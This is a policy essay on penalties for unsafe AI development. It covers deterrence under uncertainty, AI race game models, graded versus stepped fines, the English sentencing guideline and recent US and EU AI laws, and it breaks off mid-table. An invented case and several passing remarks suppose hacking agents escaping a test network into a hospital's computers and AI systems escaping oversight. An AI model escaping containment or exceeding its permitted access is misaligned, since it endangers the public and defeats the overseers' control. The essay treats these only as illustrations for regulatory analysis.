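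In the simple model, a 25 per cent chance of a $400 million penalty deters a risk-neutral company exactly as much as a certain penalty of $100 million. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that the likelihood of punishment deters far more than its severity, so governments may gain more by investing in monitoring AI companies than by raising fines. The evidence for this comes mostly from ordinary crime, and a company with a legal department may weigh penalties more rationally than a typical offender. But the case for monitoring over higher fines holds even in the simple model when a company has few assets. A company that owns only $100 million loses no more from a $400 million penalty than from a $100 million one, whereas better monitoring still raises its expected loss.

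According to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), regulators with small budgets may also choose to pursue the worst violations, which are easier to prove and can bring larger fines. A company then loses more the further it falls short of the line, but gains nothing extra by clearing it easily. Greater uncertainty makes large deviations in either direction more likely, so it hurts the company on balance. In a longer paper with almost the same title, Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will accept stricter ones to get them. The same could be true of the leading AI developers, though a company that expects lenient courts would have less reason to ask for clarity.

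Calfee and Craswell argue that uncertainty can make companies either more or less cautious, but not all theorists agree. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article, models how companies choose legal positions that have some chance of surviving a challenge. In its model, companies tend to comply more when uncertainty is lower. The two theories disagree about slight uncertainty, which Calfee and Craswell expect to produce extra caution, but both give legislators a reason to avoid great uncertainty.

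### Attitudes to risk

A risk-averse developer will pay extra to avoid a large loss. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the tendency to take too much care when a violator must pay for the full harm. Risk aversion also stops errors in a graded fine from cancelling out, because an unexpected extra $30 million hurts the developer more than an unexpected saving of $30 million helps.

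It is hard to say how risk-averse an AI company is. Investors who own shares in hundreds of companies are not much affected when one of them is fined, but managers cannot spread the risk of a prison sentence. Founders who expect enormous profits may be willing to gamble. The model also includes only one developer, whereas a company that fears losing a race to a rival may accept risks it would otherwise avoid.

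### Experiments with uncertain penalties

*The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler, 2004) reports the best-known laboratory test. The researchers gave 44 undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 27 choices on a computer. In each round, a student had 40 shekels, then worth about $8, and could stop there or take another 30 shekels and risk being caught and fined. The fines ranged from 35 to 70 shekels. At the end, the researchers picked two rounds at random and paid the students for their choices in those rounds, using coins and dice to decide who was caught.

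The researchers varied how much the students knew about the fine and the chance of being caught. In some rounds, students knew the exact figure. In others, they knew two possible figures and that each was equally likely. In the rest, they knew the two figures but not which was more likely. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a 60-shekel fine became a chance of either 5 or 15 per cent, with a fine of either 50 or 70 shekels. The average stayed the same if students treated the two figures as equally likely, and taking the money was always the better bet on average.

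Each cell in the table gives the number of times that students took the money, out of 132 choices.

| Chance of being caught | Exact fine known | Two possible fines, equally likely | Two possible fines, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance known | 75 | 53 | 49 |
| Two possible chances, equally likely | 60 | 44 | 38 |
| Two possible chances, odds unknown | 52 | 44 | 31 |

Students took the risk 57 per cent of the time when they knew both figures, and 23 per cent of the time when the odds of both were unknown. Most of the drop came from replacing one figure with two. Hiding the odds as well made a smaller, only marginally significant difference.

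The effect of an unclear chance of being caught is more surprising. An equal mix of a 5 per cent and a 15 per cent chance is a 10 per cent chance, so a person who multiplied the probabilities correctly would treat them the same. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the effect, because the range of possible losses is the same. The students seem to have disliked the uncertainty itself. Before the experiment, one of the three researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would prefer uncertain sanctions to certain ones.

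This experiment provides good evidence that unclear penalties and detection can deter people, but little evidence about the effects of an unclear legal standard. The students always knew which choice could lead to a fine. They also had only two options, so they could not take a little extra care, as the developer did at 6.7 units. The experiment cannot show whether slight uncertainty produces excessive care or great uncertainty makes people give up. People may also react differently when the law itself is unclear, since they can tell themselves that what they are doing is probably legal.

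The stakes were tiny too. At worst, a student earned nothing, and Baker and colleagues warn against applying the results to large gambles. They also discuss the objection that repeat players, such as insurance companies, face the same kind of risk so often that only the average outcome matters to them. A large AI developer resembles such a player when it risks small fines for late reports, but not when it risks a single penalty that could bankrupt it. The students also differed from companies in having no legal department or shareholders.

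Doctors, who work under a vague standard of care, are a closer comparison. Baker and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, and that doctors almost never pay damages out of their own pockets. Yet the threat of a lawsuit reportedly leads many doctors to order extra tests to protect themselves. This looks like the excessive care in Calfee and Craswell's model, although doctors may also order tests because patients want them or insurers pay for them.

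A vague law could make careful AI companies even more careful while barely affecting reckless ones, if companies differ in risk aversion the way people seem to. Baker and colleagues point to research suggesting that the most safety-conscious people are also the most risk-averse, and that prisoners are less risk-averse than students.

Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could create uncertainty about whether offenders are caught, rather than about how they are punished, for example through short, intensive campaigns of random audits. They think people find this fairer than random sentences for the same offence. An AI regulator could apply the idea by publishing exact testing rules but inspecting laboratories without warning.

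## Penalties for unsafe development in models of an AI race

The developer in Calfee and Craswell's model chooses its level of care without considering rivals, but a company in a race also has to consider what it will lose if a rival finishes first. Game theorists have built simple models of this problem, in which most of the numbers are illustrative and not measured from real companies. These models can show how a penalty might help or backfire in a race, but not how large it should be for OpenAI or Anthropic.

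### Safety as a level between 0 and 1

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

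Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Taking slightly less care raises a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it does win. These effects balance at:

safety level = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With two teams the chance is zero, and with five teams and half the enmity it is 20 per cent.

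Armstrong and colleagues did not study penalties, but we can add one to their model. Suppose the winner must pay a fine of *f* × (1 − its safety level), whether or not a disaster follows. In the five-team example, the safety level becomes (0.4 + 1.4*f*) ÷ (1 + *f*). If *f* is 0.5, half the value of a successful AI, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 27 per cent. If *f* is 1.5, it falls to zero. A large enough step penalty for any safety level below 0.8 would bring every team to exactly 0.8, because competition still discourages them from going higher.

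### Safe or unsafe

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which each company has only two options per round, SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe company pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe company pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. In each round, two rivals share an income *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie.

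A company that is never safe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. The table gives its average earnings per round before allowing for that risk, using the simplified version in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020).

| Company | Rival | Income per round | Prize, averaged per round |
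|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *b*/2 − *c* | *B*/2*W* |
| Safe | Unsafe | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *sB*/*W* |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | *b*/2 | *sB*/2*W* |

We multiply an unsafe company's total by 1 − *p*, its chance of avoiding disaster. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000, the average earnings per round are:

| Company's strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
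|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, 20% risk of disaster | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| Unsafe, 60% risk | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| Unsafe, 90% risk | 15.2 | 7.7 |

At a risk of 60 per cent, each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe they earn 30.8 each, compared with 51 if both are safe.

Two comparisons give the boundaries of this dilemma. When the prize is so large that we can ignore the income from each round, two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if *B*/2*W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *sB*/2*W*, which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But Han and colleagues assume that companies copy whichever strategy earns more, which may not be the one that is best for them jointly. Safety tends to spread if it earns more than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *B*/2*W* to be greater than (1 − *p*) × 3*sB*/2*W*,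 or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78:

- Above 78 per cent, disaster is so likely that companies choose safety without a regulator.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, companies would be better off if they were all safe, but the race makes them unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
- Below 33 per cent, the extra speed is worth more to the companies than the losses from disasters. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone.

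These boundaries apply when the prize is near. If it is so distant that income from each round matters more, safe companies often do better without help, and regulators may need to encourage risk-taking when the danger is low.

### A penalty for every unsafe company

Suppose a regulator fines every unsafe company 75 per round, enough to make both rivals choose safety whether the risk of disaster is 20 or 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the fine raises their average earnings by about two-thirds, from 30.8 to 51. At 20 per cent, it lowers their earnings by about a sixth, from 61.6 to 51, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

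Small fines barely matter in a race for a large prize. Even if a regulator caught an unsafe company in every round and confiscated that round's income, the company's average payoff against a safe rival at a 60 per cent risk would fall only from 61 to 60.

The 2020 paper examines sanctions by competitors rather than the state. A safe company slows an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research, but also slows itself. This reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone even when the sanction slows both companies equally. But sanctions that slow the rival a lot and the safe company only a little also suppress unsafe play in the innovation zone, where the companies gain from it. Rewards that speed up safe companies avoid that problem, though they usually reduce unsafe play less in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the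 risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

To punish unsafe play only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes letting companies agree with a rival to be safe and sanctioning only those that break the agreement. The sanction can come from the rival or from an outside institution. Companies that refuse to sign can be unsafe without punishment, but cautious companies stop being safe when they compete against them. In the model, this avoids over-regulation in the innovation zone and produces more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone.

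These results depend heavily on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measured social welfare by the average earnings of the companies in the race. They found similar results for disasters that hurt rival companies, but did not count harm to the public. Taken literally, the model would put all five projects, A to E, in the innovation zone, because even E has only a 1 in 10 chance of an accident.

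If a disaster harms outsiders *k* times as much as it harms the company, the lower boundary becomes (1 − 1/*s*) ÷ (1 + *k*). With *k* = 10, it falls from 33 to about 3 per cent, which moves E into the dilemma zone. D also moves there if *k* is greater than about 32. An accident that kills 50 people could easily do that much harm relative to a small company's losses, so the warning about over-regulation is much weaker for catastrophic risks than for failed products.

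The model also assumes that every company competes on equal terms. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated networks in which a few companies have far more competitors than the rest, and found that companies developed unsafely much less often. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by targeting a few well-connected companies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models for focusing on winner-takes-all contests and leaving out the social context.

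### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people played a similar game. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338; most of the others timed out or failed a comprehension test. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. A Safe choice moved a player one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payment. After each round from the fifth onwards, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending.

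The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2 but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The setback therefore worked much like a penalty that rises with unsafe conduct, except that losers never faced it.

Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that participants would choose Unsafe less often at 90 than at 60 per cent, but the rates were about the same. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices was only just statistically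 significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after controlling for other factors.

The next table shows how several factors changed the odds of an Unsafe choice after the first round, according to one of the published regressions. A value of 1 means no change, and the 95 per cent intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Factor | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
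|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.9 |
| Player chose Unsafe in round 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Maximum risk of 60% instead of 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Maximum risk of 90% instead of 10% | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

Only the effect of the rival's last choice is clear. The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take risks, is much less certain. In a more complicated regression, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third if both players had just chosen Safe, with an interval from almost no increase to 80 per cent. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds fell with each step behind.

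The researchers explored these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and warn against treating them as proof of cause and effect. The results fit the idea that one company's recklessness spreads to its rivals, in which case punishing the first offender quickly might achieve more than raising the maximum penalty. But the participants were playing for a few pounds, with no public to harm, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how AI companies would act.

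Language models are no better as stand-ins. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game, and the models followed very different strategies. Some could state the rules but miscalculated the payoffs.

### From two choices to degrees

Several models from 2026 replace the choice between SAFE and UNSAFE with a sliding scale. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading company gets ahead of it. The further ahead the company is, the higher the risk can be. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

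Fudenberg and Koh's model also has three regions, but the middle one differs from Han's. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. When it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, both are stable, and each company will do what it expects the other to do. A penalty in this middle region might only need to persuade each company that the other will slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the companies' own losses. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies took account of the harm to society, as a fine could make them do.

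The models differ on whether transparency helps. In Armstrong's five-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to about 67 per cent if every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because a leader with a close rival is tempted to take less care over safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the current industry, where companies repeatedly adjust their plans as rivals release new AI systems. It supports penalties for concealing a system's abilities.

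*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts more of them towards speed and raises the risk. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect the result to leave them worse off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar choice, in which three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent figure comes from an illustrative scenario, not from data.

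Forcing every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would still race. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the extra risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others. A fine equal to that danger would therefore need to be combined with a measure that makes winning less attractive or limits speed directly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no penalties, does not make winning less attractive and does not limit speed.

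### A regulator that does not know the risk

A regulator may have to set a penalty before it knows which zone a race is in. In the earlier example, the fine of 75 left each company 20.2 per round better off if the risk was 60 per cent, and 10.6 worse off if it was 20 per cent. If those are the only possible risks, the fine is worthwhile on average when the regulator thinks there is more than about a one in three chance that the risk is 60 per cent. Taking harm to the public into account would lower the required probability.

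When safety is a matter of degree, a regulator can also choose whether to fix the level of danger or the schedule, leaving the other uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that does not know how productive safety research will be. A ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe keeps the danger constant, but development could take much longer than expected. The regulator can keep development on schedule by fixing shares of computing power instead, though the danger could then be much greater than expected. In Gan's scenario, a regulator can promise both a ceiling and a delay of at most 12 months only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. The 12 months represent the lead over a rival, but the model does not include the rival's decisions.

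Fines have a drawback even when the regulator can enforce them perfectly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines increase spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow its spread. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, but the state has to pay for them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes a penalty that depends less on the regulator's estimate of risk. A company must deposit money before deploying a powerful AI, and it forfeits the deposit if it deploys without independent safety certification, even if no harm follows. A fine due only after an existential catastrophe would be useless, because nobody would be alive to collect it. In the paper's model, a larger deposit makes a company wait until the AI is worth more before deploying it, and this effect is stronger when the AI is more likely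 to be unsafe. The certifier would still have to decide how safe an AI must be, and because the deposit is tied to deployment, it would do nothing about an AI that escaped during testing.

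## Fines and sentences that rise with the danger

A company that forfeits a fixed deposit loses the same amount whether its AI is slightly or extremely dangerous. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the law professor Adam Kolber calls such laws bumpy, meaning that a gradual change in conduct sometimes makes an enormous difference to the legal consequence and sometimes none. Under a smooth law, a gradual change in conduct leads to a gradual change in the consequence. Sales tax is smooth, because someone who spends an extra dollar pays a few extra cents. Self-defence law is bumpy, because a defendant who used slightly too much force can spend years in prison instead of going free.

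Kolber points out that the smooth–bumpy distinction differs from the one between rules and standards. A speed limit is a precise rule, but the fine for breaking it can be bumpy (a flat $200) or smooth ($10 for each mile per hour over the limit). "Reasonable care" is a vague standard, and it is usually bumpy, because a defendant who was barely careless owes full damages.

### The case for smooth penalties

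Kolber argues that the leading theories of punishment are smooth. One holds that people deserve punishment for being blameworthy, and the other that punishment exists to prevent harm. Blameworthiness and harm both vary by degree, so neither theory explains why a tiny increase in risk should take a developer from no penalty to an enormous one.

Smooth penalties also make mistakes less costly. Suppose a step penalty of $100 million applies to any project with a 1 in 1,000 chance or higher of the accident that kills 50 people. If an assessor puts project C's risk at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000, C's developer pays $100 million instead of nothing. If the fine equalled the expected harm, with the accident valued at $500 million, the same mistake would raise it from $50,000 to $500,000.

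Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that scholars often argue about how to classify conduct without making clear what consequences should follow. It is hard to say whether C should count as "unsafe" without knowing whether its developer would then pay $50,000 or go out of business. People who disagree about whether C is unsafe might still agree on the right fine.

### Cost, error and the public message

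A smooth penalty is more expensive to apply. Under the step penalty, a court only has to decide whether project D's risk is above 1 in 1,000, not whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 20. If the fine equals the expected harm, that difference changes the fine by $20 million, and both sides will hire experts to argue about it. But lawyers already spend heavily on cases near a legal threshold, because so much depends on which side of it their client is on.

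A step penalty is exactly right in clear cases but makes large errors near the threshold, while a graded fine is likely to be somewhat wrong every time. This favours grading, because companies can usually absorb many moderate errors more easily than one ruinous error. But an estimate of AI risk could be wrong by a factor of 100, which could make even a graded fine 100 times too high.

Another objection is that a fixed line is clearer than graded penalties. Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* lists predictability among the values of criminal law, alongside fairness and proportionality. An engineer can remember "never connect a hacking test to the internet" more easily than a schedule of fines. Companies might also take a schedule to mean that any risk is acceptable if they can pay the fine.

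*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, provides some evidence for this worry. In an experiment in Israel, six daycare centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about being late, but now treated the extra time as a service they could buy. The fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee, so the result is weak evidence about penalties of $100 million. It is more relevant to small fines for AI developers, which might lead engineers to treat breaking a rule as a business expense rather than a failure to meet an obligation.

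The legal economist Robert Cooter suggested in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that officials should charge a price for harm if they can measure it more easily than they can identify the right conduct. If the right conduct is easier to identify, they should forbid anything less and set a penalty large enough to make people comply. Officials can't yet measure the expected harm from an AI project well enough to set a price, but they can identify some conduct as wrong, such as ignoring repeated escapes from a test system. This supports first convicting a company of a specific failure, then setting a fine that rises with the danger the failure created.

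### The English sentencing guideline

Courts in England and Wales already impose larger fines on businesses for more dangerous offences. When a company admits or is convicted of a health and safety offence, the judge sets the fine using the Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences*, a guideline in force since February 2016. There is no maximum fine, and the guideline covers fines from £50 to £10 million. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Council wrote it partly because the public thought sentences for the most serious offences were too low.

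The guideline is unusual because it lets courts punish the risk of harm even if nobody is hurt. Exposing people to danger is the central element of many of these offences, according to *Sentencing guidelines* in the trade magazine SHP. The judge can raise the fine if the danger causes actual harm.

In an invented AI case, a developer with a turnover of £5 billion tests hacking agents in Britain on a network that someone has left connected to the internet. An agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and staff disconnect it before any patient suffers. Engineers had complained about the connection twice, and agents had already escaped through it twice. The company pleads guilty to exposing the public to risk.

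The judge rates **culpability** as low, medium, high or very high. Ignoring employees' concerns and failing to act after earlier incidents are both signs of high culpability. A very high rating requires a deliberate breach or flagrant disregard for the law, and the prosecution cannot show either here.

The harm risked falls into one of three levels of seriousness. Level A covers death and injuries that leave someone dependent on lifelong care. Level B covers lesser injuries with substantial, long-term effects, and level C covers everything else. An attack on a hospital could kill patients, so the case is level A.

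The judge decides whether the likelihood of that harm was high, medium or low, and combines this with the harm's level to find a harm category. Category 1 is the worst.

| Likelihood of harm | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Medium | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
| Low | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 4 |

The guideline gives no probabilities for "high", "medium" and "low". The prosecution would point to the earlier escapes, and the defence would point to the many agents that never went near a hospital. Suppose the judge chooses medium, which puts the case in category 2.

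If the offence endangered a number of people or caused actual harm, the judge must consider moving the case up a category or substantially up the range within its category. The hospital had hundreds of patients, so the judge moves the case to category 1.

A company counts as large if its turnover is at least £50 million. The next table gives the starting points for high culpability. An individual, such as a manager, has high culpability if they foresaw the risk, or were wilfully blind to it, and took it anyway.

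| Harm category | Starting fine for a large company | Range | Starting sentence for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.4 million | £1.5 million to £6 million | 1 year in prison |
| 2 | £1.1 million | £550,000 to £2.9 million | 26 weeks in prison |
| 3 | £540,000 | £250,000 to £1.45 million | Fine of about six weeks' income |
| 4 | £240,000 | £120,000 to £700,000 | Fine of about four weeks' income |

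The company's fine therefore starts at £2.4 million, and the judge then adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating factors. Relevant recent convictions usually increase the fine substantially, according to Mondaq's *The Sentencing Council's new guidelines*, while a good safety record and full cooperation reduce it. This company cooperated, but it had cut its monitoring team to save money, so the judge raises the fine to £3 million.

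A £3 million fine would barely affect a company with a turnover of £5 billion. Judges can go beyond the published range if a company's turnover is far above £50 million, but British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences* notes that the guideline gives no range for companies that large. If the judge tripled the fine to £9 million, then took off a third for a guilty plea, the company would pay £6 million, or about ten and a half hours of turnover.

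Two cases show how much discretion this leaves. In *R v Whirlpool UK Appliances* (2017), a contractor died after a fall at a factory. The company had a turnover of about £700 million but low culpability, and the Court of Appeal cut its fine from £700,000 to £300,000. In a case analysed by the British Safety Council, the freight company WH Malcolm was fined £6.5 million after an overhead power line killed an 11-year-old boy at its rail depot.

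### What AI regulators could learn from the guideline

The English guideline has fairly coarse steps, but they are much smaller than the jump from no penalty to the maximum. If the judge in the AI case had thought the likelihood low instead of medium, the case would have fallen in category 2 instead of category 1, and the starting fine would have been £1.1 million instead of £2.4 million. The ranges also overlap, so a judge who is unsure which category applies can choose £2 million in either.

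The fines rise much more slowly than the danger, though. Project E is ten times as likely as D to cause its accident, but if a judge rated D's likelihood medium and E's high, E's starting fine would be only about twice D's. The manager's sentence jumps from a fine to half a year in prison between category 3 and category 2.

The guideline's fines take the largest share of turnover from the smallest companies. For the worst offences, a firm with a turnover of just under £2 million faces a starting fine of £250,000, over 12 per cent of its turnover. The starting fine of £4 million is 8 per cent of turnover for a firm with £50 million and 0.08 per cent for one with £5 billion. The Sentencing Council noted this pattern before it finalised the guideline. AI regulators would be more concerned with fines that are too small a share of turnover, because the companies they worry about most are enormous.

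### Maximum fines for AI developers

The European Union solves this by linking fines to turnover. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model if it intentionally or negligently breaks its duties. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer has made under the code of practice. Companies that use AI in ways the Act bans, such as certain kinds of manipulation, face a maximum of 7 per cent or €35 million.

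American states have mostly chosen fixed amounts. The table applies each maximum to a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, a realistic figure for one of the largest developers.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($1.5 billion) |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
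| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| California SB 27 (proposed) | $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is higher, per violation per day | Depends on the percentage, which legislators have not yet chosen |

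The company earns $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. For the smallest company that California treats as large, with revenue just over $500 million, the same fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of revenue. A company that commits many violations could pay much more, but the caps still leave little room to fine a disastrous violation more heavily than a serious one.

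SB 53's fine is supposed to be "dependent upon the severity of the violation", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, but legislators did not explain how to measure severity. California's antitrust law has the same $1 million cap but gives courts much more guidance. Courts must consider, among other things, how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted and how persistent the defendant was, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*.

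SB 53 originally capped fines at $10 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the reduction to $1 million among several changes that softened the bill, including an exception for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken the bill. New York's legislators made a similar cut to the RAISE Act, which allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the version they passed in June 2025.

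Illinois has the same maximum fines as New York, and only the Illinois attorney general can seek them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). At the signing ceremony in July 2026, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" (quoted in Fisher Phillips, *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*), but called it a beginning.

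SB 27, which California state senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, could go much further. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but worry that its penalties might be too weak, because it has no criminal penalties and legislators have not filled in the percentage of revenue that a company could be fined each day. At 1 per cent, the company in the table could owe $500 million a day. If legislators left the percentage out, it could owe $1 million a day for each violation. A violation that lasted a whole year could then cost it 0.7 per cent of its annual revenue.

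### Paperwork, speed and danger

These laws also differ in what they punish. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making certain false statements, not reporting an incident or breaking its own safety framework. Suppose D's developer publishes a framework that accepts a 1 in 50 chance of disaster each year, follows that framework and files every report on time. It would owe nothing under SB 53, even though D's risk is 50 times HSE's limit for accidents with 50 deaths.

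The fourth violation brings SB 53 closest to punishing danger. If the same developer had promised to stop at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and carried on anyway, the state could fine it. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. The Illinois law follows the same basic model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds a requirement for an annual independent third-party audit, effective in 2028. An auditor is likely to notice if D's developer breaks its framework, but can't fail the developer for having a bad framework if the law lets the company choose the risk level.

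The EU law comes closer to punishing the risk itself. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. The Commission could therefore fine D's developer for doing too little to reduce the danger, even if its documents were perfect. It would then have to decide how much mitigation was enough, which is as vague as deciding how much care was reasonable.

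California's AB 1 would move the state in the same direction. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies. Her summary doesn't give amounts for fines. SB 27 would mainly penalize speed, by limiting the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research and making them wait before using a new model to speed up that research. D's developer could follow both rules and still run D.

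The two bills are among more than a dozen on AI that legislators introduced on the same day. The package also includes criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human oversight, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Such an offence would be easier to prove than a level of risk, because prosecutors could point to an event. But a developer could run an extremely dangerous project and go unpunished because its model happened not to escape.

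### Charging for near misses

Ordinary lawsuits have the same weakness, and they also fail for the largest disasters because no company could pay the damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls these dangers uninsurable risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes making developers pay for them in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts usually reserve punitive damages, which are added to compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct.

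Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's booking system for a day, and the hospital sues for $2 million. If the evidence suggests that the same failure could easily have led to a catastrophe, the court would add damages for that risk. The Institute for Law & AI argues that liability in such near misses is the only way to make developers bear the cost of uninsurable risks, since nobody could enforce a judgment after an actual catastrophe.

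In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. In the simplest version, the court sets the damages for each successful lawsuit by dividing the expected yearly harm from a potential catastrophe by the number of near misses expected to lead to a successful lawsuit each year.

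To apply this to the five projects, suppose that the accident would kill 100,000 people instead of 50, a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million per life. Each project has a near miss every five years on average, and the victim always sues and wins.

| Project | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected harm per year | Punitive damages per near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
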